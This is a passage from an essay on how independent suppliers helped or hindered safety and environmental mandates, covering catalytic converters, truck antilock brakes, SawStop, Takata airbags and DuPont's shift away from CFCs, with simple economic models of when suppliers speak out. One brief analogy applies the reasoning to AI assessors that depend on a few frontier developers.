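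The chemistry was already known when it reached the market. In 1971 Johnson Matthey filed a patent on a platinum catalyst with added rhodium, the metal that breaks down nitrogen oxides, and in 1973 UOP proposed a three-way converter. Carl Keith and John Mooney at Engelhard also added ceria, which absorbs oxygen when the exhaust has too much and releases it when there is too little. Ceria helps the catalyst cope with small swings in the air-fuel mixture, but not large ones. When Johnson Matthey and Volkswagen tried a platinum-rhodium catalyst on a Beetle whose fuel injection had no feedback from the exhaust, it had only a limited effect on the pollutants.

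Bosch, the German components company, supplied the missing control. Its zirconia sensor measured the oxygen in the exhaust, and an electronic unit continuously adjusted the fuel injection, adding fuel when there was too much oxygen and cutting back when there was too little. Volvo and Saab already used Bosch fuel injection on some of their cars, and Engelhard supplied a catalyst with about five parts of platinum to one of rhodium. The system was called Lambda-Sond, after the air-fuel ratio and the sensor.

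Dexter concludes that the two Swedish carmakers contributed comparatively little to the technical development. They mainly contributed a car with the right fuel system and a willingness to sell it. General Motors' vice president for environmental affairs, by contrast, was still calling the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility" in early 1975.

### California's test of the Volvo

Volvo and its suppliers submitted a 1977 model to California's Air Resources Board, which announced the results on 2 June 1976. The figures below are in grams per mile. The Volvo figures are averages over four cars and include an allowance for 50,000 miles of wear.

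| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo with three-way converter | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Clean Air Act goals | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.40 |
| California limits for 1977 | 0.41 | 9.0 | 1.50 |
| Federal limits in 1976 | 1.50 | 15.0 | 3.10 |

The cars beat the goal for nitrogen oxides by more than half and the goal for carbon monoxide by 18 percent. They also averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, more than the dirtier 1976 Volvos sold in the other 49 states. Volvo had been able to remove two older controls that increased fuel use, one that fed exhaust back into the engine and one that delayed the spark.

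US carmakers were furious, and Ford's head of car engineering called the announcement "half a press release". Critics said that California's test procedure was easier than the EPA's and that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. They also said that fuel injection cost $150 more than a carburettor, that the system might not suit engines with more than four cylinders, and that the world would run short of rhodium.

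Several of these objections soon weakened. Early in 1977 Ford itself announced a three-way system for 30,000 small cars in California, using a Bosch sensor and an electronically controlled carburettor instead of fuel injection. A new sensor cost $10 to $15, and the EPA apparently accepted that owners would have to replace it. By late 1979 carmakers were selling three-way systems on six- and eight-cylinder engines. The rhodium worry was more serious. South African mines yield about 19 parts of platinum for each part of rhodium, but Engelhard's catalyst used five parts to one, so it needed far more rhodium than the mines could supply with the platinum. California replied that a catalyst with the mines' own ratio would also work, and General Motors was still trying to make one in 1978.

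The results came out while Congress was debating whether to postpone the 1978 limits to 1985 and perhaps drop nitrogen oxide controls altogether. Governor Jerry Brown wrote to Congress in support of the state's position. Even so, California proposed a gradual tightening that would reach the full goals in 1981, rather than asking Congress to keep the 1978 limits.

In 1977, Congress kept the original goals for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but postponed them to the early 1980s. It also relaxed the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0, nearly six times what the test Volvos emitted. Dexter thinks the test was probably a major factor in keeping the limits as strict as they were. This is plausible because the test made it hard to argue that nobody could control nitrogen oxides. But his evidence is the timing and the publicity, and he doesn't identify any vote that the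 test changed.

### How much credit the suppliers deserve

Histories of the converter tend to favour whichever company their informants worked for. Invention & Technology drew on engineers from Corning and Engelhard. Tao and colleagues, who interviewed Acres of Johnson Matthey, call that company the key innovator. Dexter wrote for the Department of Transportation and had less reason to favour one firm, but he worked mainly from trade magazines, newspapers and annual reports, which seldom cover carmakers' laboratory work.

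He concludes that carmakers would not have adopted the three-way converter without the initiative of the catalyst makers, chiefly UOP and Engelhard. The work depended on chemistry and precious metals, which these companies understood better than carmakers did. UOP had worked on car converters since 1957 and Engelhard since 1964. The main parts of the Volvo system also came from outside the car industry.

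General Motors invested around $215 million and built ten million converters in under two years, so it was not simply waiting for a supplier to solve the problem. But it still bought catalyst from Engelhard, and it turned to Degussa, a German precious-metals company, for its three-way converters. Its record shows that a regulated firm could do the manufacturing and much of the lobbying, but not that it could have managed without outside chemistry.

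Honda is a clearer example of a carmaker that managed on its own. Its catalyst-free engine, which the EPA had certified in 1972, burned a rich layer of fuel mixture above a lean one, which made combustion more complete. Ford and Chrysler had bought licences to build it, which made their pleas to Congress harder to believe. The evidence that the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits were feasible therefore did not depend only on catalyst makers.

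Efficient engines burn hot, which produces more nitrogen oxides, so neither Honda's engine nor Chrysler's "lean-burn" design could meet the strictest nitrogen oxide limits without extra devices. In 1975 California set a limit of 1.5 grams per mile for 1977 cars. Chrysler then cut its plans for lean-burn cars from 200,000 to 65,000, and some industry observers suspected that regulation was the reason. If regulators had not tightened the nitrogen oxide limit, the catalyst makers might have faced much stronger competition.

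Volvo and Saab had commercial reasons to move first. Swedish wages were soaring and the krona was rising against the dollar, so their cars were becoming expensive in the United States, and both companies decided to compete on technology. Volvo planned to sell 10,000 cars with the new system in the first model year. Saab hoped to sell 4,000, about half its 1976 US sales. Buying parts from a supplier let Volvo comply before its rivals, but Engelhard also needed Volvo. Dexter says the standards might have ended up much weaker without foreign carmakers in the US market, and he attributes the converter's success to a fortunate mix of circumstances.

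The suppliers' technology had also existed for years without getting into cars. The French engineer Eugene Houdry had built a platinum "catalytic muffler" for cars by 1959, but the lead in petrol would have ruined it and few customers wanted one. Engelhard, whose main customers were oil companies, did not want to push too hard for unleaded petrol. It revived its catalyst team to work on cars in February 1970, when President Nixon announced an early version of the new standards. There is good evidence that suppliers solved the hardest technical problems, but they did so because the law had created a market, and particular carmakers helped them reach it.

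### What the patents show

Patents offer a check on these accounts because they don't depend on anyone's memory. For *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007), Lee, Veloso and Hounshell collected 2,098 US patents on car emission control that companies applied for between 1970 and 1998. They searched by patent class and keyword, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant results. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, when California and then Congress began tightening the limits again. Ten of the 15 companies with the most patents were suppliers, including Engelhard, Corning, UOP and Bosch. The other five were the carmakers Toyota, Ford, General Motors, Nissan and Honda.

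To test whether stricter rules led to more patents, the study estimated a model that, in simplified form, is

$$E(y_{it})=\exp\left(\alpha_T+\beta_T S_{t-\tau}+\delta X_{it}+\theta Z_t+\mu_i\right).$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of patents that firm $i$ applied for in year $t$, and $S$ is the strictness of the rules some time earlier. $X$ is the firm's market share, $Z$ is industry-wide trends such as the total number of car patents, and $\mu_i$ is the firm's own tendency to patent. Because $\alpha_T$ and $\beta_T$ can change between periods, the effect of regulation in the model can be larger in the 1970s than in the 1980s. Lee and colleagues conclude that the standards induced innovation and that US firms became more innovative relative to foreign ones. The published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2011), reports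 that both carmakers and component suppliers innovated under the standards.

This supports the view that the law drove the work, but it cannot show how much credit suppliers deserve, because a count gives Bagley's extrusion die the same weight as a trivial improvement to a bracket. The study measured strictness by the estimated cost of emission equipment per car, about $746 for a 90 percent cut. But that cost depends partly on the inventors' skill, so a cheaper converter would make the same limit look less strict.

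In the companion study comparing emission and safety patents, Lee and colleagues also found that emission patents rose and fell partly with car patents in general, so some of the surge may have had little to do with exhaust. They describe how inventive effort moved after 1975 from catalysts to the electronics that control the air-fuel mixture. Carmakers could do more of that work themselves. General Motors, for example, bought the catalyst for its three-way systems from Degussa but made its own oxygen sensors.

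## When a supplier gains by contradicting its customers

Catalyst makers that defended the 1975 limits at the 1972 hearings were telling a government agency that their future customers were wrong. In March 1973 Engelhard told the EPA that it had lost Chrysler's business because it had done so.

### Engelhard's charge against Chrysler

An Engelhard representative testified that Chrysler had refused to buy Engelhard's catalysts partly because the company had argued so forcefully at the 1972 hearings. According to Dexter, Chrysler replied that it had chosen UOP for economic reasons. The charge mattered because the law required a good-faith effort to comply before a delay could be granted, and rejecting the best converter in retaliation would hardly have counted as one. The EPA subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler documents and added two days of hearings.

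The EPA's findings, printed by the U.S. Senate, show that Engelhard had supplied catalysts for Chrysler's test cars but lost out on the contract for the 1975 models. Dexter, relying on a newspaper report, writes that Chrysler cut off Engelhard as a supplier, but Engelhard did not yet have that contract.

In May 1972 Chrysler's emissions committee ranked Engelhard first among the makers of honeycomb catalysts, and the head of its emissions programme said the company had to choose a design within ten days. Chrysler then put off the choice and spent the summer testing pellet catalysts, partly because it expected them to be cheaper. The honeycombs did better, but on 15 September Chrysler signed a letter of intent with UOP, whose honeycombs it had never tried on a car. All nine of its durability test cars with honeycombs had used Engelhard's. When Chrysler began testing UOP's version in December,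 two of the first three failed badly, and Chrysler blamed engine faults.

Chrysler gave several reasons for choosing UOP. It hoped UOP could adapt the heat-resistant alumina in its pellets to coat a honeycomb, and it found UOP more willing to share its knowledge. Samples of Engelhard's newest catalyst had been hard to get. Engelhard had also insisted on supplying 65 percent of Chrysler's needs, while UOP would accept as little as 40 percent. Ruckelshaus saw some merit in the complaint about samples but found none of these explanations fully convincing.

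He thought price explained more. Chrysler's purchasing department was given a list of four acceptable suppliers and picked the lowest bidder, UOP, whose bid was about $5 a car below Engelhard's. In March 1973 Chrysler gave UOP the rest of its orders as well, saving about $7 on each car affected. In its submission to the EPA that same month, Chrysler called Engelhard's catalyst "the most active and durable" of all those tested. Saving money at the expense of performance also fitted Chrysler's wider record, since it was spending between a sixth and a tenth as much on emission control as Ford or General Motors.

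The best evidence of retaliation came from a meeting on 22 September 1972, a week after the letter of intent. Witnesses from the two companies disagreed under oath about what a Chrysler executive had said there. The handwritten notes for Chrysler's own minutes recorded a remark like the one both Engelhard representatives remembered, so Ruckelshaus thought Engelhard's version more probable. But even a hostile remark would not prove that hostility decided the contract, because the cheaper bid might have won anyway. Ruckelshaus concluded that the record did not settle whether Chrysler had retaliated.

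He also found, "with serious reservations", that Chrysler had acted in good faith. His decisive reason was that the opposite finding could have forced the company to close in 1975, badly hurting its workers and suppliers. The good-faith clause thus gave an outspoken supplier little protection, because it let the EPA investigate but the only penalty was too severe to use in a doubtful case.

### What Engelhard and UOP had at stake

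Dexter attributes the catalyst makers' boldness to their market position. They sold carmakers no other products that a quarrel could endanger, and the car industry offered them a large new market. Engelhard's existing market was far smaller. Carl Keith, who led its catalyst research, told Invention & Technology that sales of catalysts for forklift trucks could not have justified the cost of his work, and that he always had cars in mind.

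The EPA expected Americans to buy at least ten million cars in the 1975 model year and put the catalyst's share of the cost at about $57 a car. By those figures, the market would have been worth about $570 million a year to suppliers if every car had needed a catalyst. UOP's total sales were about $700 million a year when Dexter wrote. A rule that required catalysts only in California would have guaranteed about a tenth of that market, or $57 million.

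At the 1973 hearings, Engelhard, UOP, Matthey Bishop, W. R. Grace and Corning warned that introducing catalysts on a limited scale would make them more expensive, because factories would lose economies of scale. These suppliers had good reason to resist a limited introduction, though their warning may also have been true. Ruckelshaus gave it limited weight because suppliers had also said that smaller or existing factories could keep the price increase down.

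Engelhard was better placed than UOP to survive a customer's anger. According to Dexter, it had many times UOP's sales, secure markets in precious metals and plenty of cash to invest. UOP came to car catalysts from oil refining, and Dexter describes it as more inventive and daring than Engelhard, but also more fragile. In 1975 one debtor's bankruptcy left UOP so short of cash that it became a subsidiary of Signal, a company whose products included car turbochargers. From then on, a quarrel with a carmaker could also have put the parent company's sales at risk.

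Dexter calls the relationship between the two types of firm "almost symbiotic". Engelhard could champion the converter against the carmakers' opposition, while UOP could win their favour as a capable supplier that depended on them. UOP benefited, and by the late 1970s it was the sole catalyst supplier to Chrysler, Nissan, Fiat and Toyo Kogyo (the maker of Mazda cars). Its Chrysler contract ran until the 1982 model year. But Dexter also names UOP as a leading advocate of the technology, so the contrast has limits, and he had no evidence of how either company decided what to say in public.

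### When speaking out pays

A supplier deciding whether to speak has to compare a better chance of a new market with the risk of losing a customer. Let $q_0$ be the chance that the mandate survives if the supplier stays silent, and $q_1$ the chance if it speaks. Let $G$ be the profit the supplier would make from the mandate, $r$ the chance that an offended customer retaliates, and $B$ the profit on the business it already does with that customer. Speaking pays when

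$$(q_1-q_0)\,G>rB.$$

Dexter's explanation is that $B$ was close to zero for the catalyst makers. But Engelhard's complaint concerned the new converter contract, which $B$ leaves out. If the offended customer would have provided a share $s$ of the supplier's profit from the mandate, the condition becomes

$$(q_1-q_0)\,G>r\,(B+q_1sG).$$

In the following example with invented numbers, speaking raises the mandate's chance of survival from 50 to 60 percent and carries a 30 percent chance that the customer retaliates. The newcomer has $10 million of existing profit at risk, and the established parts maker has $200 million. Each would earn $100 million from the mandate. The table's figures are in millions of dollars.

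| Supplier | Customer's share of the new profit | Expected gain from speaking | Expected loss of existing profit | Expected loss of new profit | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 15% | 10 | 3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Newcomer with one dominant customer | 50% | 10 | 3 | 9 | −2 |
| Established parts maker | 15% | 10 | 60 | 2.7 | −52.7 |

The established parts maker should stay silent even if speaking would guarantee the mandate's survival, because its expected gain would rise only to $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to lose on existing business. This is the situation Dexter had in mind. But a newcomer with almost no existing business to lose should also stay silent if one customer would provide half of its new profit. Engelhard could sell to several large carmakers, and it kept both Ford and General Motors as customers. An AI assessor that could work for only a handful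 of frontier developers would be more exposed to losing any one of them.

The chance of retaliation also depends on how much it would hurt the customer. A carmaker with only one usable source of catalysts would hurt itself by refusing to buy from that source. UOP's lower bid meant that Chrysler could do without Engelhard and save money, so competition between suppliers made it riskier for any one of them to contradict a carmaker.

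The same reasoning applies when a regulator weighs testimony from suppliers that agree with their customers. In 1973 Walker Manufacturing, which made the cans that hold catalysts, strongly supported the carmakers' warnings about production problems, and W. R. Grace did so more mildly. Ruckelshaus gave this evidence weight because a delay was against the catalyst companies' financial interest. That reasoning holds only if the suppliers had little to gain from pleasing the carmakers. A supplier with enough other business at stake could profit from endorsing a delay even if it lost some converter sales. Grace and Walker had also both developed devices for California in 1964 that the carmakers never bought, so they may instead have been wary of building factories for another market that might not appear.

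### Why suppliers wait for one another to speak

If Engelhard's testimony helped save the mandate, UOP shared the benefit without taking the risk. UOP also won the contract that Engelhard had lost. Each supplier therefore has reason to let another speak out, even when suppliers as a whole would gain from someone doing so.

Suppose five newcomers would share the $100 million of profit equally. With the same probabilities as before, a newcomer that testifies has an expected gain of only $2 million and expected losses of about $3.5 million, so it stays silent. Its testimony would also have given each of the other four an expected gain of $2 million.

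The economist Mancur Olson analysed this kind of free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When everyone in a group benefits from a political success, each member is tempted to leave the cost to others. Olson argued that small groups overcome this problem more easily because one member may gain enough to act alone. Larger groups need a way to get members to contribute, such as services reserved for those who pay. Engelhard is a plausible example of a member large enough to act alone.

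A trade association can spread the cost of lobbying over many suppliers. It also makes retaliation harder, because a carmaker that needs converters cannot refuse to buy from every supplier. In the example, if the association's lobbying cut each member's risk of retaliation from 30 to 5 percent, the expected losses would fall to about $0.6 million, and each member could expect a net gain before paying its dues. But an association may have trouble taking a clear position if some members sell other parts to carmakers and want to keep those customers happy.

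Suppliers of pollution controls do organise to influence regulation. *Redealing the Cards* (Canton, 2007) describes a joint campaign by Britain's Environmental Industries Commission and a European federation of environmental technology suppliers. The two groups wanted the European Commission to count the economic benefits of environmental protection, such as lower health costs, when it assessed new rules. Canton also reports that Germany kept its law supporting renewable electricity in 1997 after a major effort by the German Wind Energy Association.

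### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. The term refers to laws in the American South that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, while bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while serving the bootleggers' interests.

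Environmental groups and catalyst makers resembled Yandle's Baptists and bootleggers, except that the catalyst makers' business was legal and their product cut pollution. Yandle's account suggests that such an alliance can keep a rule in place, but that the partner who profits will also try to shape its details. A supplier may want a limit just strict enough to rule out a competing technology, or one stricter than the public benefit justifies.

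The interim limits of April 1973 only partly fit this prediction. They guaranteed catalyst sales in California, but not the national market that suppliers stood to gain from.

A later European dispute fits better. Canton describes how a 1993 directive on car emissions became a contest between catalytic converters and a cleaner engine developed by Peugeot. The engine was the more efficient way to meet a mild limit, while the converter was more efficient for a strict one. German carmakers and their suppliers, chiefly Bosch, pushed for a strict limit, while Peugeot's former chairman Jacques Calvet lobbied to make its engine the European norm. The final directive was stricter than the first draft. The suppliers had little reason to fear retaliation, because their customers also wanted the strict rule. The outcome is consistent with successful lobbying, but Canton doesn't show that the lobbying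 caused it.

### What the economic models predict

Economists call the makers of pollution controls the "eco-industry". Canton models its lobbying with a tax on pollution, which is simpler to analyse than a limit with a deadline. A polluting firm chooses how much abatement $a$ to buy at price $p$ when it pays a tax $t$ on each unit of pollution. If $w(a)$ is the pollution that the purchase removes, the firm buys abatement up to the point where

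$$p=t\,w'(a).$$

The firm buys abatement until the last unit costs as much as it saves in tax. If $w(a)=2\sqrt{a}$, for example, the firm buys $a=(t/p)^2$. Doubling the tax then quadruples its purchases at a given price, which is why suppliers want a higher tax.

In Canton's model, an elected government sets a tax by weighing public welfare against political contributions. Polluters, environmentalists and the eco-industry each offer contributions that depend on the tax. The eco-industry lobbies for a higher tax and polluters for a lower one. A joint lobby for both industries can favour a higher tax if the extra profit from selling abatement abroad outweighs what polluters lose at home. Environmentalists may want a lower domestic tax, because a higher one raises the world price of abatement and leads foreign firms to buy less of it. Lobbying can therefore push the tax up or down, and the model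 gives no general reason to expect a standard that is too strict.

The model leaves out the danger that Engelhard described. Its polluters buy abatement at the market price and do not punish a supplier for its lobbying, so the model probably overstates how readily suppliers speak out when their customers oppose a rule.

In other models, the suppliers themselves have market power. David and Sinclair-Desgagné (2005), in *Environmental Regulation and the Eco-Industry*, assume that suppliers are few enough to influence prices, and conclude that the best pollution tax is then higher than the harm that pollution does. The formula above can illustrate why. If each unit of abatement costs a monopolist $c$ to produce, it profits most by charging $2c$. Polluters then buy only $(t/2c)^2$ units, a quarter of what they would buy at cost. The government would have to set the tax at twice the harm done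 by a unit of pollution to get them to buy the efficient amount. The best tax would be somewhat lower if it also led firms to cut production.

The form of regulation, whether a tax, a quota or a design standard, also affects how much polluters cut their purchases when the price rises. A rule that in practice requires one converter per car leaves buyers little room to cut back, so a sole supplier could charge a great deal. According to *Environmental Regulation and the Eco-Industry*, a voluntary scheme may fail unless the suppliers themselves are willing to take part.

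Canton places the economist Mads Greaker's work in a related group of models, in which countries trade with each other and an eco-industry can give a government strategic reasons for its choice of environmental policy. Those models assume that suppliers take the policy as given, so they do not explain lobbying. Canton, David and Sinclair-Desgagné (2008), in *Environmental Regulation and Horizontal Mergers in the Eco-industry*, add that environmental policy changes suppliers' incentives to merge, and that these mergers have an additional effect on welfare because they change how much pollution firms clean up.

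The early converter market gives only limited support to fears of a monopoly. Engelhard eventually licensed its basic patent to rivals for free, and Chrysler could choose from four acceptable suppliers in 1972. That competition protected car buyers from a monopoly price, but it also made Engelhard easier to replace.

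## Mandates that suppliers failed, distorted or were not needed for

Catalytic converters and airbags are the usual examples of suppliers helping a mandate succeed. People still discuss them largely because both became standard equipment on US cars, so they are poor evidence of how often such mandates work.

Let $s$ be the chance that a mandate succeeds when independent suppliers support it. Two such mandates drawn at random would both succeed with probability $s^2$, which is 81 percent if $s$ is 0.9 but only 9 percent if $s$ is 0.3. Two successes would therefore be good evidence for the higher figure, since they are nine times as likely under it. But if a writer picks two cases because they succeeded, both will be successes whatever $s$ is, so they provide no evidence about $s$, and mandates that went differently are more informative.

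### Antilock brakes for trucks

In the early 1970s, heavy trucks needed about 50 percent more distance than cars to stop from 60 miles an hour, and they tended to skid out of control in a panic stop. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, responded with Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 121. The agency's 1970 proposal required a truck to stop from 60 miles an hour within 217 feet on a dry road. The truck had to stay within a 12-foot lane, and no wheel could lock for more than a moment.

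NHTSA maintained that this was a performance standard and did not require any particular device. Truck makers replied that they could not meet it without antilock brakes, which use a sensor to track each wheel's speed and a small computer to release the brake briefly when a wheel is about to lock. A federal appeals court later agreed that truck makers needed antilock brakes to meet the standard, in Judge Ely's opinion in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978).

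Commercial Motor's *Anti-skid equipment is big business in USA* named ten American manufacturers of anti-skid systems competing in 1973 for a market worth $75 million to $100 million a year. One was a division of General Motors, which also made trucks. The manufacturers were spending about $60 million on tooling, and an official at Mack Trucks expected only four of them to survive. Wagner Electric reported 1.5 million miles of testing with 30 truck fleets. The president of Echlin, which owned another supplier, told stock analysts that a Greyhound bus had run between Chicago and Seattle for six months without a mechanical problem. Turvill (1973), in *Comparative Analysis of Air Brake Antiskid Systems*, wrote from a truck builder's point of view and was less confident, because the early deadline had forced suppliers to introduce their systems with very little road experience.

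NHTSA postponed the standard several times. In December 1974, days before the deadline, Transportation Secretary Claude Brinegar advised President Ford to let the standard take effect. His memo is in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Truck Brake Regulations* (1974). Most truck makers wanted the rule cancelled or delayed indefinitely, but every component maker wanted it to go ahead. Brinegar wrote that the component makers had invested about $250 million and hired 3,000 to 4,000 people. Kelsey-Hayes estimated an indefinite delay would cost it $27.7 million, and its lawyer assured NHTSA that the company would never sell an unreliable antilock system. Wagner threatened to sue. The White House's price-stability council did not accept the department's cost-benefit analysis, but it agreed that a delay would cause economic disruption.

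The suppliers' losses were a legitimate reason to hesitate before granting a delay. In the threshold $L_r/(L_r+L_g)$ from the converter dispute, they increase $L_g$, the loss from wrongly granting a delay, so a regulator needs less confidence in the technology to refuse one. But they are not evidence that the brakes work, so they should not change the regulator's estimate of whether the brakes do. Brinegar's memo cited the suppliers' investment together with the claim that the technology was "sound and reliable", and those same suppliers were a main source for the claim.

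The standard took effect in early 1975, and the brakes soon began to malfunction. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its new trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices malfunctioned. A General Motors check found 59 percent not working. In March 1976 Consolidated found faults on 48 percent of the trailers it surveyed. These checks covered few vehicles, as the court acknowledged, but their results were consistent with other reports. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some warning lights flashed continuously, so drivers or fleet managers disconnected them. Greyhound, whose trouble-free bus had featured in Echlin's sales pitch, disconnected the antilock on its new buses when they arrived.

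If its antilock system failed, a new truck could be more dangerous than an old one. Truck makers had fitted stronger front brakes to meet the shorter stopping distances, and without a working antilock these could lock the wheels, pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife. Wagner had called even the suggestion of a delay "completely irresponsible", but in 1975 it petitioned NHTSA to relax the stopping distances.

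Each axle needed its own antilock unit, which was part of the difficulty. If each unit works with probability $p$, independently of the others, all the units on a truck and trailer with $n$ axles work with probability $p^n$. With five axles and units that are 95 percent reliable, all five work on only 77 percent of rigs. Raising that to 99 percent would require units that are 99.8 percent reliable. A supplier could therefore report a good record for its units while many rigs had a fault.

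Paccar, which built Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, challenged the standard together with the truckers' trade association. In April 1978 the court struck down the 60-mile-an-hour stopping distances and suspended the antilock requirement until NHTSA had better evidence. The agency had already relaxed the distance four times, to 293 feet. Before the deadline, its only reliability testing of the new components was one study that left out stops at higher speeds. In the summer of 1975 it tested three tractor-trailers. Otherwise it relied on testimony from some manufacturers and the absence of reported accidents caused by antilock. The court accepted that trucks needed better brakes. In *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from NHTSA to a trailer maker, Levin (1978) explained that the standard as a whole remained in effect.

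Antilock brakes for trucks later succeeded. In 1987 Freightliner became the first US heavy-truck maker to introduce them, according to *Antilock Brake Systems for the North America Truck Market* (1990). NHTSA then had researchers follow antilock-equipped trucks and trailers in ordinary service. The agency reported in the Federal Register (1998) that the researchers found the systems reliable and durable, and that the extra maintenance cost for tractors was less than 1 percent. NHTSA cited these fleet studies and its own road tests in the Federal Register (1995) when it required antilock again.

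Both the devices and the agency's testing had improved by then, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Still, the faults appeared soon after delivery, so fleet trials before 1975 would probably have exposed many of them. The EPA had also been more cautious with the converter, requiring it first in California, whereas NHTSA applied its truck standard nationwide.

### SawStop and the patented saw brake

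The inventors of SawStop had a working device, but its patents complicated the case for requiring it. SawStop detects electrical contact between a table saw's spinning blade and the user's body, then stops the blade and drops it below the table fast enough to prevent a serious injury. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* dates the invention to 1999.

People associated with SawStop petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) for a federal rule. According to its 2023 Federal Register notice, the commission began the rulemaking in 2011 and received about 1,600 comments. In 2017 it proposed a performance standard that required saws to cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe, standing in for a finger, that approached the blade at one metre per second. The commission published a revised proposal in November 2023.

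Any saw maker could choose its own way to meet this limit, but patents restricted use of the obvious method. According to CPSC staff, SawStop owned patents on the technology until July 2017, when Tooltechnic Systems bought the company and became the patents' legal owner. SawStop was not the only patent holder, since a commissioner critical of the 2023 proposal also wrote to the Felder Group for information about its patents. But SawStop also sold saws, so its rivals might have had to pay a competitor for permission to keep selling theirs.

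A mandate can greatly increase what a patent holder is able to charge. Suppose a rival earns $m$ on each ordinary saw, a brake costs $c$ to build, and buyers will pay $v$ extra for a saw that has one. Without a rule, the rival will pay a licence fee $f$ only if

$$f<v-c.$$

With a rule, it can no longer sell ordinary saws. Its alternative is to leave the market and lose $m$, so it will pay up to

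$$f<m+v-c.$$

If $m$ is $50, $c$ is $80 and $v$ is $100, the highest fee the rival will accept rises from $20 to $70. The increase is the rival's entire profit on an ordinary saw. A binding promise to license the patents cheaply, made before the rule took effect, would remove most of this advantage. Engelhard's free licences had a similar effect in the converter market.

The Power Tool Institute, which represents SawStop's rivals, argued in *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the rule would more than double the price of table saws and that some manufacturers might leave the market. In *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy found the CPSC's analysis of the effects on small firms deficient. The Federal Trade Commission also recommended rolling back the proposal. The National Consumers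 League replied that blade contact injures an estimated 54,850 Americans a year, resulting in 4,000 amputations, and costs society more than $4 billion, according to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*.

The commission announced in August 2025 that it was abandoning the rule and formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that any future rule would require a new proposal.

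In its *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025), CPSC cited competition as one reason for dropping the rule, objecting to rules that give foreign competitors unfair advantages. But the same statement also withdrew proposals on off-road vehicles and aerosol dusters, and attributed the change to new leadership. The patents gave opponents a strong argument, but a commission with these priorities might well have dropped the rule without it.

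### Takata's airbag inflators

Takata was an independent supplier that met the demand created by a mandate, and its airbags killed people. It began selling airbags in 1987, four years before Congress passed a law requiring front airbags in cars built after 1 September 1997. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Takata became one of the world's three largest airbag makers. The committee also cites media reports that in 2001 the company switched to ammonium nitrate as the main ingredient of its propellant, which burns to inflate the bag.

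Ammonium nitrate breaks down after years of exposure to moisture and changing temperatures. It can then burn too fast and burst its metal housing, sending fragments through the airbag at the driver or passenger. Automotive Fleet reported that NHTSA and its independent expert confirmed this explanation after reviewing three separate investigations.

NHTSA's *The State of the Takata Recalls* (2017) counted about 46 million inflators in 34 million US vehicles from 19 manufacturers. According to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021), by January 2021 the recalls covered about 67 million inflators, about 17 million of which still needed repair or tracing, and eighteen people in the United States had died. Good Morning America reported that some owners had to return for a second repair because the first had only replaced an old Takata inflator with a newer one. Takata filed for bankruptcy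 in 2017.

The defect reached 19 carmakers because they all bought from the same company. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance of a serious hidden defect. If 19 carmakers each use a different supplier, on average about one will be affected, and the chance that all 19 will be is practically zero. If they all share one supplier, the average is the same, but there is a 5 percent chance that every carmaker is affected at once. Repairs are then much harder, because the companies able to make replacements have to supply the whole industry on top of their normal production.

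The law required airbags but not ammonium nitrate propellant, and carmakers could have bought from another supplier. But the mandate did guarantee that any defect in a large supplier's airbags would end up in a great many cars. Crash tests on new cars would not have revealed this defect, because the propellant took years to degrade. The emission rules, by contrast, required cars to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first. None of this shows that the airbag mandate was a mistake, since that would depend on how many lives airbags saved.

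### CFC makers that replaced their own product

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam and for cleaning electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont had more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont went from opposing limits on CFCs to supporting them.

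By the late 1970s DuPont's scientists had identified several possible substitutes for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. When the threat of regulation faded in the early 1980s, the company stopped funding the research, because customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and in September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to halving production. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

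CFCs had become a poor business. US restrictions on spray cans had left manufacturers with too much capacity, and prices adjusted for inflation had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with higher margins and fewer competitors able to make them. For example, a company that earns 10 cents a unit on 100 units of an old product makes $10, but it would make $24 by selling only 40 units of a substitute that earns 60 cents a unit. But customers will only switch if nobody can sell them the old product, so DuPont needed a rule that also bound its rivals.

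Once the rule was expected, the work went quickly. DuPont researchers had filed 20 patents on a new family of refrigerants, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), by the end of 1989, according to ACHR News. One DuPont team took its process for making the best-known HFC, HFC-134a, from computer model to commercial use in under three years. No outside inventor had to show that these chemicals were possible, because DuPont, the regulated firm, expected to profit from doing so itself.

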